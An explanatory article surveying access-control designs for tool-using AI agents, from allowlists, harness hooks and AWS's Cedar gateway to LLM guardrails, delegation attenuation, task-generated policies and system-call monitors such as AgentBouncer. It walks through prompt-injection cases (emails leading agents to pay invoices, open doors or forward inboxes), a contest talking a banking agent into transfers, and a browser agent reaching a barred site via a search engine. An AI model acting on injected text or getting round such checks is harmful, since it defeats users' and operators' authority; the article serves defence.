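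Forced tool choice is a bigger problem for the prompting results. In the main experiment, the models had to call a tool on every task, so they could not refuse or ask a question. Uppala also tested them without this requirement, on 140 legitimate requests and 100 that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the allowlist, Haiku called no tool in 99 of those 100 cases. The requests were different, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but a fair share of Haiku's 11.5% may come from the forced choice. All three models are also small, and Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

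The effect on legitimate work was mixed:

| Model | Success with no guidance | Success with allowlist | Success with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6% | 77.9% | 82.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.4% | 19.3% | 18.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.3% | 60.7% | 48.6% |

The proxy didn't refuse any permitted calls, so Qwen's drop must come from the model choosing differently when given a different list of tools. Haiku did badly in every condition, which suggests that the tasks or the scoring suited it poorly. With filtering, Llama still called a tool in 71 of the 100 cases where no permitted tool could do the job. Those calls were all authorised, but even a useless call can change something if the tool writes data.

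Filtering is fast enough that the delay hardly matters. The proxy took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to produce a tool list and 4.4 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, with most of that time spent on a database query. Model responses take between half a second and 30 seconds. Uppala measured the proxy on a single machine without a real network, and the figures cover listing tools rather than checking calls.

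### A hook in the harness

A hook can check the arguments as well as the tool. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, a specification for such hooks. Uchibeke founded the company that runs its reference implementation. The harness pauses each tool call and sends it to a policy engine, which compares it with a signed "passport" listing the agent's capabilities and limits. If the policy service doesn't respond, the harness must refuse the call, although operators can switch this off during development. A decision takes a median of 53 milliseconds, not counting the client's network delay.

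The company tested the design in a public contest that offered $5,000 for talking an AI banking agent into an unauthorised transfer. Under a permissive policy, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded, and in about a quarter of attempts the model never made the transfer call. Under the strictest policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded, but that policy gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of $0, so the setup again guaranteed the result. The contest shows that persuading the model doesn't change the policy engine's decision, but not how well a policy that a real bank could use would separate honest transfers from fraudulent ones.

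A hook runs in the program it is meant to restrict. Uchibeke acknowledges that the guarantee holds only if the harness calls the hook every time. The hook also receives a shell command as text and cannot track what the command does once it starts, which requires monitoring at the system-call level.

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a released ABAC system that enforces decisions in the harness but makes them on a central server. A developer adds about ten lines of code to connect a client, which sits between the agent framework and its tools. The client sends each tool call to the server and enforces the server's decision. In XACML's terms, the client is the enforcement point and the server is the decision point. One server can handle agents on many machines.

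AgentGuard's policies can refer to the agent's identity, the tool's attributes, the arguments, the target address and the history of the session. The server can apply fixed rules, ask an LLM or send the call to a person for review. For the retailer, a rule could allow refunds under $500 and send larger ones to a supervisor. Administrators can write rules in AgentGuard's policy language or fill in forms, and the same interface shows which rules matched each call.

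AgentGuard's weak point is on the client side, where the agent program supplies the identity, session, role and trust level that the policies test. If someone compromises that program, it can report a higher trust level or skip the client, and the design includes no independent source to check the reported values against. Luo and colleagues call AgentGuard "mandatory access control", a term for rules that the restricted program cannot change. That term fits the policy on the server better than the ten lines of code inside the agent. They report no measurements of attacks stopped, legitimate work lost or time added, so it's hard to say how well AgentGuard works in practice.

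### AWS's gateway

A gateway enforces policy outside the agent's program. Policy in AgentCore, the AWS product that uses Cedar to control tool calls, works this way and became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). In *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, AWS argues that security designers should treat the LLM as an untrusted actor and put the check outside both the agent and the tools.

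A refund passes through the gateway like this:

1. An administrator writes Cedar policies and attaches them to the gateway, which from then on blocks every call that no policy permits.
2. The agent asks the gateway for its tools. The gateway evaluates the policies with the arguments still unknown, a technique called partial evaluation, and omits any tool that it would refuse whatever the arguments were. The refund tool stays on the list if some refunds are permitted.
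3. The agent calls the refund tool, and the gateway builds a Cedar request. The principal comes from the user's or agent's signed token, the action is the tool's name, and the arguments go into the request's context.
4. Cedar returns Allow or Deny, and the gateway forwards the call or refuses it and logs the decision.

AWS gives an example policy for a rule almost identical to the retailer's. AWS states the requirement as refunds of "$500 or less", but the policy tests `context.input.amount < 500`, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. AWS's automated analysis looks for policies that permit everything or nothing, contain impossible conditions or conflict with each other, so it would not catch a limit that is wrong by one cent.

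The resource in the Cedar request is the gateway, not the order or the customer's account. Policies can test claims in the token, the tool's arguments, and circumstances such as the time of day. This suits rules about who may call which tool with which values. Rules about the object a tool acts on, such as whether a file is confidential, are harder to write because the token or the call has to include that information.

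Test modes can easily leave a system unprotected. An administrator can set the whole policy engine to enforce its decisions or only log them, and can also set individual policies to log-only, which means they don't affect the decision. If the retailer adds a new forbid policy in this mode next to an active permit policy, the forbidden calls still go through and the violations are only logged. Log-only mode is useful because a new rule can break legitimate work, but someone has to remember to start enforcing the rule after testing it.

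AWS has since started to offer both positions in one product, Greenlight. The preview opened on 1 December 2026, according to Wheatley's *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (2026). Greenlight can run inside coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex or work with agents behind an AgentCore gateway, according to CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026).

### When another model makes the decision

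Some guards use an LLM to decide whether to allow a tool call. AgentGuard has this option, and Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes a similar one in AgentCore, where a Cedar policy can set a threshold for a score from a separate guardrail check. Cedar applies the threshold deterministically, but an inaccurate score can still lead to a wrong decision.

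*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guardrails, here meaning models that review an agent's actions, take account of authorisation. Each of its 50 scenarios places one fixed operation in four contexts, two lawful and two forbidden. For example, a refund might be lawful while an employee's delegated authority is active and forbidden after the employer withdraws it. A guardrail that always approves refunds, or never does, gets two of the four contexts wrong. Three security experts labelled all 200 contexts and were unanimous on 186.

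The test used 160 of these contexts and eight guardrail configurations. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard got every one right. Others did poorly. Nemotron approved 58 of the 80 forbidden requests, and Qwen3Guard approved 72, though Jing and colleagues had included Qwen3Guard as a control. It classifies content as safe or unsafe, and a refund looks equally safe to it whether or not the refund is permitted.

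Counting blocked requests can make a guardrail look much better than it is. In one configuration, Qwen3.5-9B had to list the policy's requirements and its evidence along with its decision. It let through none of the 80 forbidden requests, but 58 of them were blocked only because the model's output was malformed and the enforcement point rejected any output it couldn't parse. Only 10 of the 80 lawful requests succeeded. When Jing and colleagues forced the output into a valid format, 71 lawful requests succeeded and the model still let through no forbidden ones. In repeat runs with more randomness in sampling, the repaired version let through as many as six forbidden requests.

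A harder test used 1,215 requests from public examples of formal policies. Of these, 1,181 were for OpenFGA, an engine that derives permissions from relationships such as ownership, and 34 were for Cedar. The engines' decisions served as the correct answers.

| Reviewer | Forbidden requests approved, of 448 | Lawful requests approved, of 767 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 12 | 588 |
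| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, then Safeguard | 0 | 586 |

Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved only one request, letting a user called Bob view a folder because he owned a document inside it. Adding Safeguard as a second reviewer fixed this but blocked 171 lawful requests that Qwen3.5-27B had approved. That is a poor trade unless wrong approvals are extremely harmful.

Even the best result gives little reason to use a model where a formal policy exists. Qwen3.5-27B produced a median of 2,733 tokens per decision to approximate an answer that the policy engine computes exactly. A model reviewer makes more sense when the rule exists only in ordinary language. The two perfect scores are encouraging for that use, but an AI helped draft the scenarios, and each case is a single decision. The contexts vary in things like the scope or status of a permission, so the scores don't show whether the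 reviewer can resist text that an attacker wrote to fool it.

### What the resource can still check

A check at the resource covers callers that have no guard of their own, and it can use the stored record. For example, the payment company can compare a refund with the original payment instead of relying on the agent's arguments. AWS objects that checks in the code of many tools become hard to audit and manage. OASIS addressed the same problem by sharing only the decision point, whereas AWS's gateway also centralises enforcement. Central enforcement is simpler to run, but requests that reach a resource by another route go unchecked unless the resource has its own check.

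Uppala compares the proxy to a database that enforces permissions on individual rows instead of relying on applications to follow them. The comparison works better as an argument for checking permissions at the resource, because a proxy that uses only roles and tool tags can't distinguish one customer's row from another's.

A check at the resource also has a limitation, because the resource may not receive the user's identity. Suppose a customer asks the retailer's agent about a late parcel, and an injected instruction leads the agent to look up somebody else's order. If the agent uses the same credential for every customer, the order database cannot distinguish this lookup from a legitimate one. AWS lists sharing a credential in this way as a common mistake and recommends passing the user's identity with each call, so that the services behind the tools can apply that user's permissions.

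## Where the attributes come from

The retailer's order database follows its own rules even when it releases the wrong customer's order, because its decision depends on the facts it receives. A well-written policy can refuse a request when a fact is missing, but it cannot distinguish a wrong fact from a right one.

Suppose a company lets its agent send a file outside only if the file is public. The agent calls `send_file` with a file name, an address and the argument `classification: "public"`. If the enforcement point copies that argument into the request, the decision point returns Permit whatever the file contains. The model wrote the value, perhaps because an email it had read described the file as public. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) warns that an ABAC decision can depend on "attributes produced by the very model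 it governs".

| Kind of attribute | Example | Source the agent can't normally change | Source the agent or an attacker can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The user's department | The personnel database, using the identity in a signed token | A user name in the tool call's arguments |
| Action | Updating a record | A mapping from tool calls to operations, which administrators maintain | The tool's description of itself |
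| Resource | A file's classification | The document store | A label in the tool call's arguments |
| Environment | The time, or the purpose of the request | The server's clock for the time, but nothing comparable for the purpose | The agent's explanation of what it is doing |

Even a source in the third column is safe only if the agent lacks permission to edit it. An agent that can relabel files in the document store can mark a file as public in one call and send it in the next.

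Environment attributes can also mean something different when an agent makes the request. The hospital's rule that requests must come from inside the building was a reasonable way to check where Nancy Smith was. But if her agent runs on a hospital server, its requests come from inside the building even when she is at home.

### The confused deputy

The classic case of confusion about the subject involves a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the incident, with some inessential details changed. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

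1. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Tymshare wanted it to record statistics in a file there called STAT, so it gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in SYSX.
2. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.
3. Tymshare kept its billing records in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. A user gave BILL as the name of the debugging file.
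4. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The operating system saw that the compiler had the licence and allowed it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and it had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody added the licence. Finding the problem in advance would have required examining every place where the compiler wrote a file.

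The obvious fixes didn't work well. Stopping the compiler from writing debugging output to SYSX would have blocked people with legitimate access to that directory, while protecting only BILL would have left the other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

Hardy's answer was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user passes the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler has its own capability for STAT. A user without access to BILL has no capability for that file, and so can't pass one to the compiler.

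An attribute-based system can make the same distinction if every request specifies whose authority it uses. A programmer could arrange this for the compiler because separate pieces of its code write statistics and debugging output. An LLM agent has no such division, because everything it reads goes into one context.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a modern case in which a smart home agent serves both the owner and guests. The agent can open the front door, but guests are not allowed to have it do so. If the lock checks only that a request comes from the agent, a guest who persuades the agent to open the door gets in, because the agent has all the authority that the owner's requests might need. Passing the guest's identity to the lock fixes this, since the lock can then check the guest's permissions instead of the agent's.

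That fix would not stop the attack Ji and colleagues tried. They combined the owner's request to read messages from guests with a malicious instruction to ignore that request and open the door. The attack remained highly feasible even with SecAlign, a training method meant to make models resist prompt injection. If the malicious text arrives in a guest's message, the owner is still the user, so the lock receives the correct identity and opens. Stopping the attack requires provenance, a record of which inputs may have influenced the call.

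### Users, organisations, agents and sub-agents

"The subject" of an agent's request may be several parties at once. Surapani and colleagues arrange them in a principal hierarchy with five layers:

| Layer | Principal | Part in the request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human user | Asks for the task and is the source of its authority |
| 1 | Operator | Deploys the agent, chooses its tools, sets policy and supplies credentials |
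| 2 | Orchestrator agent | Interprets the task, divides it up and selects tools |
| 3 | Sub-agents | Carry out parts of the task for the orchestrator |
| 4 | Tool endpoints | Perform the operations and return results |

These parties can have different permissions. A user may ask for something the operator forbids, and an operator may install tools that a particular user is not allowed to use. Tool endpoints are awkward because they can be both a resource to protect and a source of hostile text, as an email inbox is.

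Surapani and colleagues work through an example in which a user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user only authorised reading. The sub-agent calls the payment service with a valid credential, and the service pays. The service can authenticate its caller, but it cannot detect that the request came from an email and exceeded what the user had authorised.

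Each common credential carries only part of the information the payment service needs. An API key shows only that the caller has the key. A workload identity shows which program is running, but not which user it is working for. An OpenID Connect assertion identifies the user but doesn't show that the user agreed to the requested action. An OAuth scope such as `email.send` allows the caller to send email, but it doesn't specify the task or the recipient.

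XACML's subject categories can hold most of the missing facts. OASIS included them because some decisions depend on more than one person, as when a large financial transaction needs two approvals. Here the user is the access subject, and the orchestrator and sub-agent are intermediary subjects. Two other categories describe the code that generated the request and the machine that sent it. A policy could then require the user to have payment authority and both agents to be approved for finance work.

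The categories are less useful for recording a chain of delegation. XACML's bags of values are unordered, so a list of intermediaries does not show which agent gave authority to which. A company can define extra categories for each step, but every enforcement point then has to fill them in accurately. If the finance sub-agent's harness names the sub-agent as the access subject and leaves out everyone else, the payment service receives a valid request with an incomplete delegation history.

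### Delegated authority may only shrink

The usual rule for delegation is attenuation: authority can stay the same or narrow at each step, but never widen. The invoice orchestrator had permission only to read, so it could not have given its sub-agent permission to pay. Some credentials enforce this rule cryptographically. An orchestrator that holds a macaroon, a token that carries restrictions, can derive a narrower one for a sub-agent by adding a time limit or a permitted recipient. The service that receives the token still has to understand the restrictions.

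Attenuation also depends on the first grant being narrow enough. Someone who tells an agent to "triage these tickets" has stated a goal without saying which operations are acceptable, and careful delegation further down the chain cannot supply the missing limit.

A limit can also disappear between systems. In an example from Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly. The system then issues a credential that simply allows sending email. The mail service validates the credential correctly and would deliver anything to anyone. Zhou and Zhang express the missing requirement as

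α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the approved policy, M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, and E gives all the effects those controls allow. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms, such as recipients and content, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. The credential allows an email to Bob, but ⟦P⟧ does not include it, so the requirement fails.

Separate limits can also add up to more than the user authorised. If a user authorises one purchase and the orchestrator permits two sub-agents to buy one item each, the user can end up with two items even though both sub-agents obeyed their limits and neither delegation exceeded the orchestrator's own authority. Preventing this requires a shared record in which an agent reserves the purchase before making it, because the problem can't be detected from either sub-agent's attributes.

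### Turning a tool call into an operation on a record

AWS's gateway passes a tool call's name and arguments to Cedar largely unchanged. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, instead use a connector to translate each call into a typed operation on particular records and fields. They work at the software company Redpanda and released a simplified version of its production system, which they call Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE).

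Suppose an agent asks for a list of issues from Jira, a system for tracking work on projects:

1. The platform attaches the agent's registered identity outside the call's arguments, so the agent can't claim to be a different one.
2. The connector identifies the action as "list" and the resource as the collection of issues. It also extracts the requested filter and the maximum number of results.
3. OBPE checks the owner policy, written by whoever is responsible for the data, and then any policy for this particular agent.
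4. If both allow the call, OBPE can narrow the query, for instance to one project, before sending it to Jira.
5. When the records come back, OBPE discards those the agent may not see. It then removes or masks protected fields and passes the rest to the model.

In the last step, the facts about the resource come from the stored records, so the agent can't reclassify a confidential issue as public by describing it that way. Step 3 applies attenuation to policies. Only the owner policy can grant access, and an agent's policy can only restrict it. If T(S) is everything that owner policy S allows, and T(S, A) is what remains after adding agent policy A, then T(S, A) ⊆ T(S). Millstone and colleagues prove this under several conditions, including that the connector exposes every field the policy may need to inspect or change.

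That condition is easy to break. If an administrator adds a field for customers' phone numbers to Jira and nobody updates the connector, no rule can protect the new field, because the policy has no name for it. If the connector passes unknown fields through, the phone numbers reach the model and the log shows an ordinary permitted call. Millstone and colleagues say that OBPE must deny anything outside the mapping unless another control governs it. For records with an open-ended set of fields, they require a finite list of allowed fields.

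Omitting a field from an update has a different risk, because the service may erase the stored value of any field missing from the request. OBPE can delete a forbidden field from the agent's request before forwarding it, but this is safe only if the service leaves missing fields unchanged. The connector's author has to know how the service treats missing fields and deny the call when omission is unsafe.

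Connectors take work to build because few tools declare the structure of their output. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers did so. A correct mapping can also go out of date. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same.

### How well the typed boundary worked

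Millstone and colleagues tested OBPE on 71 tasks, using imitation versions of Jira and the IT support system ServiceNow. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Some agents had no rules about handling data, some had six in the prompt, and some had those six plus OBPE. These and several secondary comparisons totaled 3,621 trials.

| Outcome | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Prompt rules and OBPE |
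|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the final answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Any of these failures | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Requested task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Useful work completed safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The prompt rules made the agents reveal less protected data in their final answers but barely reduced how much they saw. Adding OBPE to the prompt rules cut the failure rate by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). This main estimate gives each scenario equal weight because some had more variants than others. Another model that kept rephrasing its attacks caused a failure in 173 of 231 completed runs with prompt rules alone and in 2 of 227 with OBPE.

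The drop in fulfilled tasks looks worse than it is because 12 of the 71 tasks asked for something that the policy denied or put on hold, and an LLM judge counted those as unfulfilled. Only five tasks should have passed through OBPE unchanged. Agents fulfilled those 90.0% of the time, but five is far too few to estimate how much ordinary work OBPE would disrupt.

A separate comparison roughly shows how much protection a connector loses if it recognises records but not their fields. With Sonnet, controls on calls and whole records prevented failures in 46.7% of trials. Also removing protected fields raised this to 69.4%, and masking other fields and restricting writes raised it to 88.6%. Searching the remaining text for patterns such as passwords brought it to 100%, though Millstone and colleagues do not promise that pattern matching will find every secret.

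OBPE did not stop agents from inferring protected information. In four trials, the model never received a protected email address, but the agent reconstructed it from a person's name and the usual address format and included it in the answer. In 116 trials of the main comparison, a mapping problem caused the imitation service to mishandle queries after OBPE had added its own conditions, and in 65 of them the service applied a broader filter than it should have. Leaving out all 116 changed the estimated reduction only slightly, to 40.5 points.

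Millstone and colleagues wrote the connectors and assembled the tasks and policies, so I expect a company's own mapping of a live Jira system to contain more mistakes.

 The near-zero failure rate mainly shows that OBPE enforces correct facts reliably.

### Whether purpose can be an attribute

The invoice payment could still be wrong even if every attribute discussed so far is correct. The user may have authority to pay invoices and the payee may be a registered supplier, but the user only asked for a summary. A rule that permits only what the user's task needs would block the payment, provided that the system can determine whether the task needs it and supply the result as an attribute.

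Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action outside the minimal set needed to fulfil the user's request. They acknowledge that this set is "oracle-defined and often not known in advance", so the definition assumes a source of perfect answers. An agent often has to read something before anyone can tell what the task involves.

A task may not have a single minimal set of permissions. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways to prepare a report. One processes approved records locally, while the other retrieves a larger dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need all of its permissions, even though the task can be done without them. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the agent to look first for an adequate plan within its existing permissions, and to ask for more only if it finds none. Sometimes neither of two plans is clearly less intrusive, for instance when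 one reads more sensitive data and the other discloses data to an outsider.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for roles because nobody could reset an employee's permissions for every task. Task-based permissions may be more practical for agents because an agent's task arrives as text, so software can compute permissions when the work is assigned. But someone or something still has to interpret the text, and in most current designs another model does this.

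### Conseca and Progent

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, a system in which a model writes a new policy for each task. Tsai and Bagdasarian argue that fixed rules can't anticipate every situation a general-purpose agent will meet. For example, deleting an email may be right when the user wants to clear out junk but wrong when the user wants a summary.

The policy-writing model receives the user's request, the tool documentation and context the developer trusts, such as email addresses and file names. It does not receive the contents of emails, so instructions injected there can't change the policy. Ordinary code then checks each action against the policy. In one example, the request is to answer urgent work emails, and the model's policy forbids deleting emails and allows sending them only from Alice, to a work address, with "urgent" in the subject.

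That example contains a mistake that a reviewer could easily miss. According to the stated reason, the recipient must be on the work email list, but the pattern matches any address that contains "@work.com", including one that ends in "@work.com.example.net". Conseca relies on experts, possibly automated ones, to check that the reasons match the rules.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 invented tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without a policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and zero with a fixed policy that blocked all changes. The permissive policy did not block an injected request to forward security emails, while Conseca blocked it except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. Neither fixed policy resembles what a competent administrator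 would write, so the test is weak evidence against fixed policies in general.

Keeping untrusted text away from the policy writer can also hide details of the task from it. If the user says "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", Conseca has to write the policy without reading the email. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the design assumes the policy writer is safe, and that a hijacked agent could cause harm by combining actions that each look harmless.

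Progent, from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, lets the policy change as the agent learns more. Their example begins with a user asking an agent to do what an email from Alice says:

1. A model writes an initial policy that allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack.
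3. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one did not. It does, so the change needs approval.
4. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes limiting posts to that name. This only removes permissions, so Progent applies it automatically.
5. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If the model falls for it and proposes allowing this, the solver flags another expansion.

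If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent automatically accepts a new policy P′ only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P). The solver can prove whether this condition holds, but not whether an expansion serves the user's purpose. It can't distinguish the legitimate change in step 2 from the malicious one in step 5, so the approver has to decide. Automatic narrowing can also cause harm. If an attacker supplies a false Slack name in step 4, Progent could restrict posts to the attacker's account, since the earlier policy already allowed posts to it.

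On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with prompt injections, Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, they fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents and policy writer used GPT-4o, so the starting rates don't describe current models. Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every expansion in these tests, so the low rates came from the model writing good policies, with no expansions refused. The initial AgentDojo policy, without updates, reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. Human review brought the rate to zero, and only 6% of proposed updates were expansions that needed approval.

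### Fixed policies as a ceiling

People can review and test a fixed policy before anyone relies on it, which is its main advantage. A policy written for one task may be discarded before anyone reads it, and models make serious mistakes when they write policies. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) found that a model, in a single attempt, got 62.5% of its deny policies wrong and left out the ownership condition in 60% of the policies that needed one. A typical error turned "the assigned nurse" into any nurse. Those policies came from written rules rather than user requests, but a task policy can fail in the same way.

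Training agents to use less authority could reduce the number of bad requests. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model this way and reduced uses of excess authority by 6.99 percentage points in a 400-task study. They had to define beforehand what authority was sufficient for each task, and they don't consider the training a replacement for permission checks.

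Fixed and generated policies can work together, but what they allow depends on how a system combines them. Progent checks a fixed "generic" policy first and consults the generated task policy only if the generic one neither allows nor forbids the call. Shi and colleagues state that the combination never allows more than the generic policy does. Their algorithm doesn't guarantee this, because the task policy can allow a call that the generic policy doesn't mention and would have blocked by default. The task policy can't override an explicit prohibition in the generic policy, but it also can't narrow an explicit permission.

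OBPE's arrangement of owner and agent policies suits a model-written policy better. The company would write a fixed policy that sets the most any agent may do, and the generated policy could only remove permissions for the current task. A mistake about the user's purpose might block useful work or fail to block an unnecessary action, but it could never authorise anything the fixed policy forbids.

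## Tools whose actions cannot be listed in advance

A fixed policy can only limit actions its author can describe. A refund tool is easy to describe because it does one thing, and its arguments give the order and the amount. Command shells, code interpreters and browsers are much harder to describe. A shell gives the policy a single action to test, "run this text". The effects of that action depend on the program the text starts, the files already on the machine and whatever arrives over the network.

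For example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent runs `python check.py`. The table compares this command with a customer service agent's refund call.

| Attribute | `refund(order=1182, amount=40)` | `python check.py` |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The service agent, acting for a customer | The coding agent, acting for the developer, although somebody else may have written the script |
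| Action | Issue a refund | Start Python, after which the script may read, write, delete or send |
| Resource | Order 1182 | One script, plus any files and servers it turns out to use |
| Environment | The time and the state of the account | Also the installed packages, the stored passwords and the replies of other servers |

A rule can test everything important about the refund before it happens. It can also test the text of the shell command, but that text omits most of the facts that matter. Reading the script would help only a little, because the script may load other code or fetch instructions from a server. The same command can also do something different later if somebody edits the script.

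According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), enforcement guarantees normally require a policy written in a precise formal language and a well-defined set of actions for it to cover. Agents with general-purpose tools have no such set of actions, since they combine tools as they go and can visit any web address.

Browser agents act by clicking, typing and scrolling, and the same click may open an email or delete it. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *ceLLMate* that a rule about screen coordinates would make no sense, because a given point means different things on different sites and screens. When they barred an agent from navigating directly to one site, it reached the site through a search engine.

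A common defence for shells is a denylist, a list of commands or text patterns that the agent may not use. Rashidi's July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reports a test of 1,709 denylists from GitHub in which 69.0% to 98.6% proved fragile, depending on the type of bypass. A denylist is also a set of negative rules, which OASIS advises policy authors to avoid where they can.

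### Checking effects at a lower level

The main alternative is to check effects where they happen. To open a file, start another program or connect to a server, a program normally has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) describes the system call as the only legal crossing between a program and the kernel, with fully specified side effects. If `check.py` tries to delete a password file, the kernel receives a request to delete that file, so the policy again has a definite action and resource to test.

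Checks at this level also cover programs that the agent starts indirectly. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a guard on tool calls misses a `git commit` inside a script that the agent wrote earlier.

ceLLMate applies the same idea to browsers. Clicks that change something on a website eventually produce a web request, and a request to GitLab's address for adding a login key has a clear meaning. ceLLMate checks these requests against a policy, which adds 7.25–15% to the delay. It needs a map from each site's requests to their meanings, and Meng and colleagues hope that website developers will publish one.

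Security researchers were checking system calls long before LLM agents existed. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes lessons from building Janus, a tool that paused a program's system calls while a separate monitor decided whether to allow them. Even experienced Unix programmers made mistakes when implementing this kind of check.

Some of Janus's problems came from copying information that the kernel already had. Janus kept its own record of which type of network connection a program had open, and a program could make the record wrong by rearranging its connections. Several reviewers missed the mistake, and it remained for years until a rewrite exposed it. Garfinkel recommends querying the kernel directly.

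Programs could also reach a resource indirectly, for instance by having another program fetch it. They could also change what a file name referred to after Janus checked it but before the kernel used it. Garfinkel describes three successively stricter rules for symbolic links (file names that point to other files), and each leaves a gap.

Refusing a system call can create a security problem. Some programs start with administrator rights and then make a system call to give them up. Many never check whether that call succeeded, so if the monitor refuses it, the program keeps running with rights it was supposed to give up. Garfinkel advises either allowing these calls or stopping the program.

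### How AgentBouncer decides

Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, apply system-call checks to coding agents. In one of their tests, the agent has a tool called `validate_patch`. The tool checks a proposed code change, as advertised, but it also deletes a file of password data. Nothing in the tool call reveals the deletion. AgentBouncer handles it as follows:

1. The tool asks the kernel to delete the file. The kernel pauses the call and passes it to AgentBouncer, which runs outside the container that holds the tools.
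2. AgentBouncer turns the call into an access request, which consists of an operation, a resource and, for files, whether the access is a read or a write.
3. It searches its cache for an earlier decision on the same request. The cache lasts for one task only.
4. If it finds none, it consults a fixed profile. The default profile has 60 rules, all of which allow routine requests such as running standard system programs. Users can add rules that deny.
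5. If no rule matches, it checks a second cache for folders whose whole contents the arbiter has already approved.
6. If that fails too, an LLM acts as arbiter. It receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call and the access request. It refuses anything unsafe, and the less necessary a request seems, the surer it has to be that the request is safe.
7. The arbiter refuses the deletion, so the kernel returns a permission error. The rest of the tool can still run, and AgentBouncer adds a note about the refusal to the tool's output.

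The arbiter's answer can depend on the task. Adding a line to the shell's start-up file is reasonable if the user wants to change the shell's settings, but suspicious if the user only wants a README file updated. The user's purpose therefore becomes an attribute in the decision, and a model interprets it.

Network traffic needs separate treatment because, at the system-call level, installing a package and sending a stolen password to an attacker both look like an encrypted connection to some address. AgentBouncer forces outgoing traffic through a proxy that decrypts web requests, so the arbiter receives each request's full address and contents.

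### AgentBouncer's results

Joos and Pradel created 340 attacks by combining 85 attack goals with four delivery methods: injected instructions, a malicious tool, a planted script and poisoned code in the repository. They attached each attack to a real software task. GPT-5.6 Luna served as both agent and arbiter. The last two columns of the table come from runs without any attack.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved | Harmless tool calls that failed |
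|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% | – |
| AgentSpec: fixed rules on tool calls | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool: a model classifies tool calls | 11.5% | 1.2% | 71.6% |
| Drift: a model compares tool calls with a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% | 1.0% |
| AgentSentinel: a model reviews system events afterwards | 33.8% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% | 0.3% |
| AgentBouncer without the arbiter | 0% | 8.2% | 13.9% |

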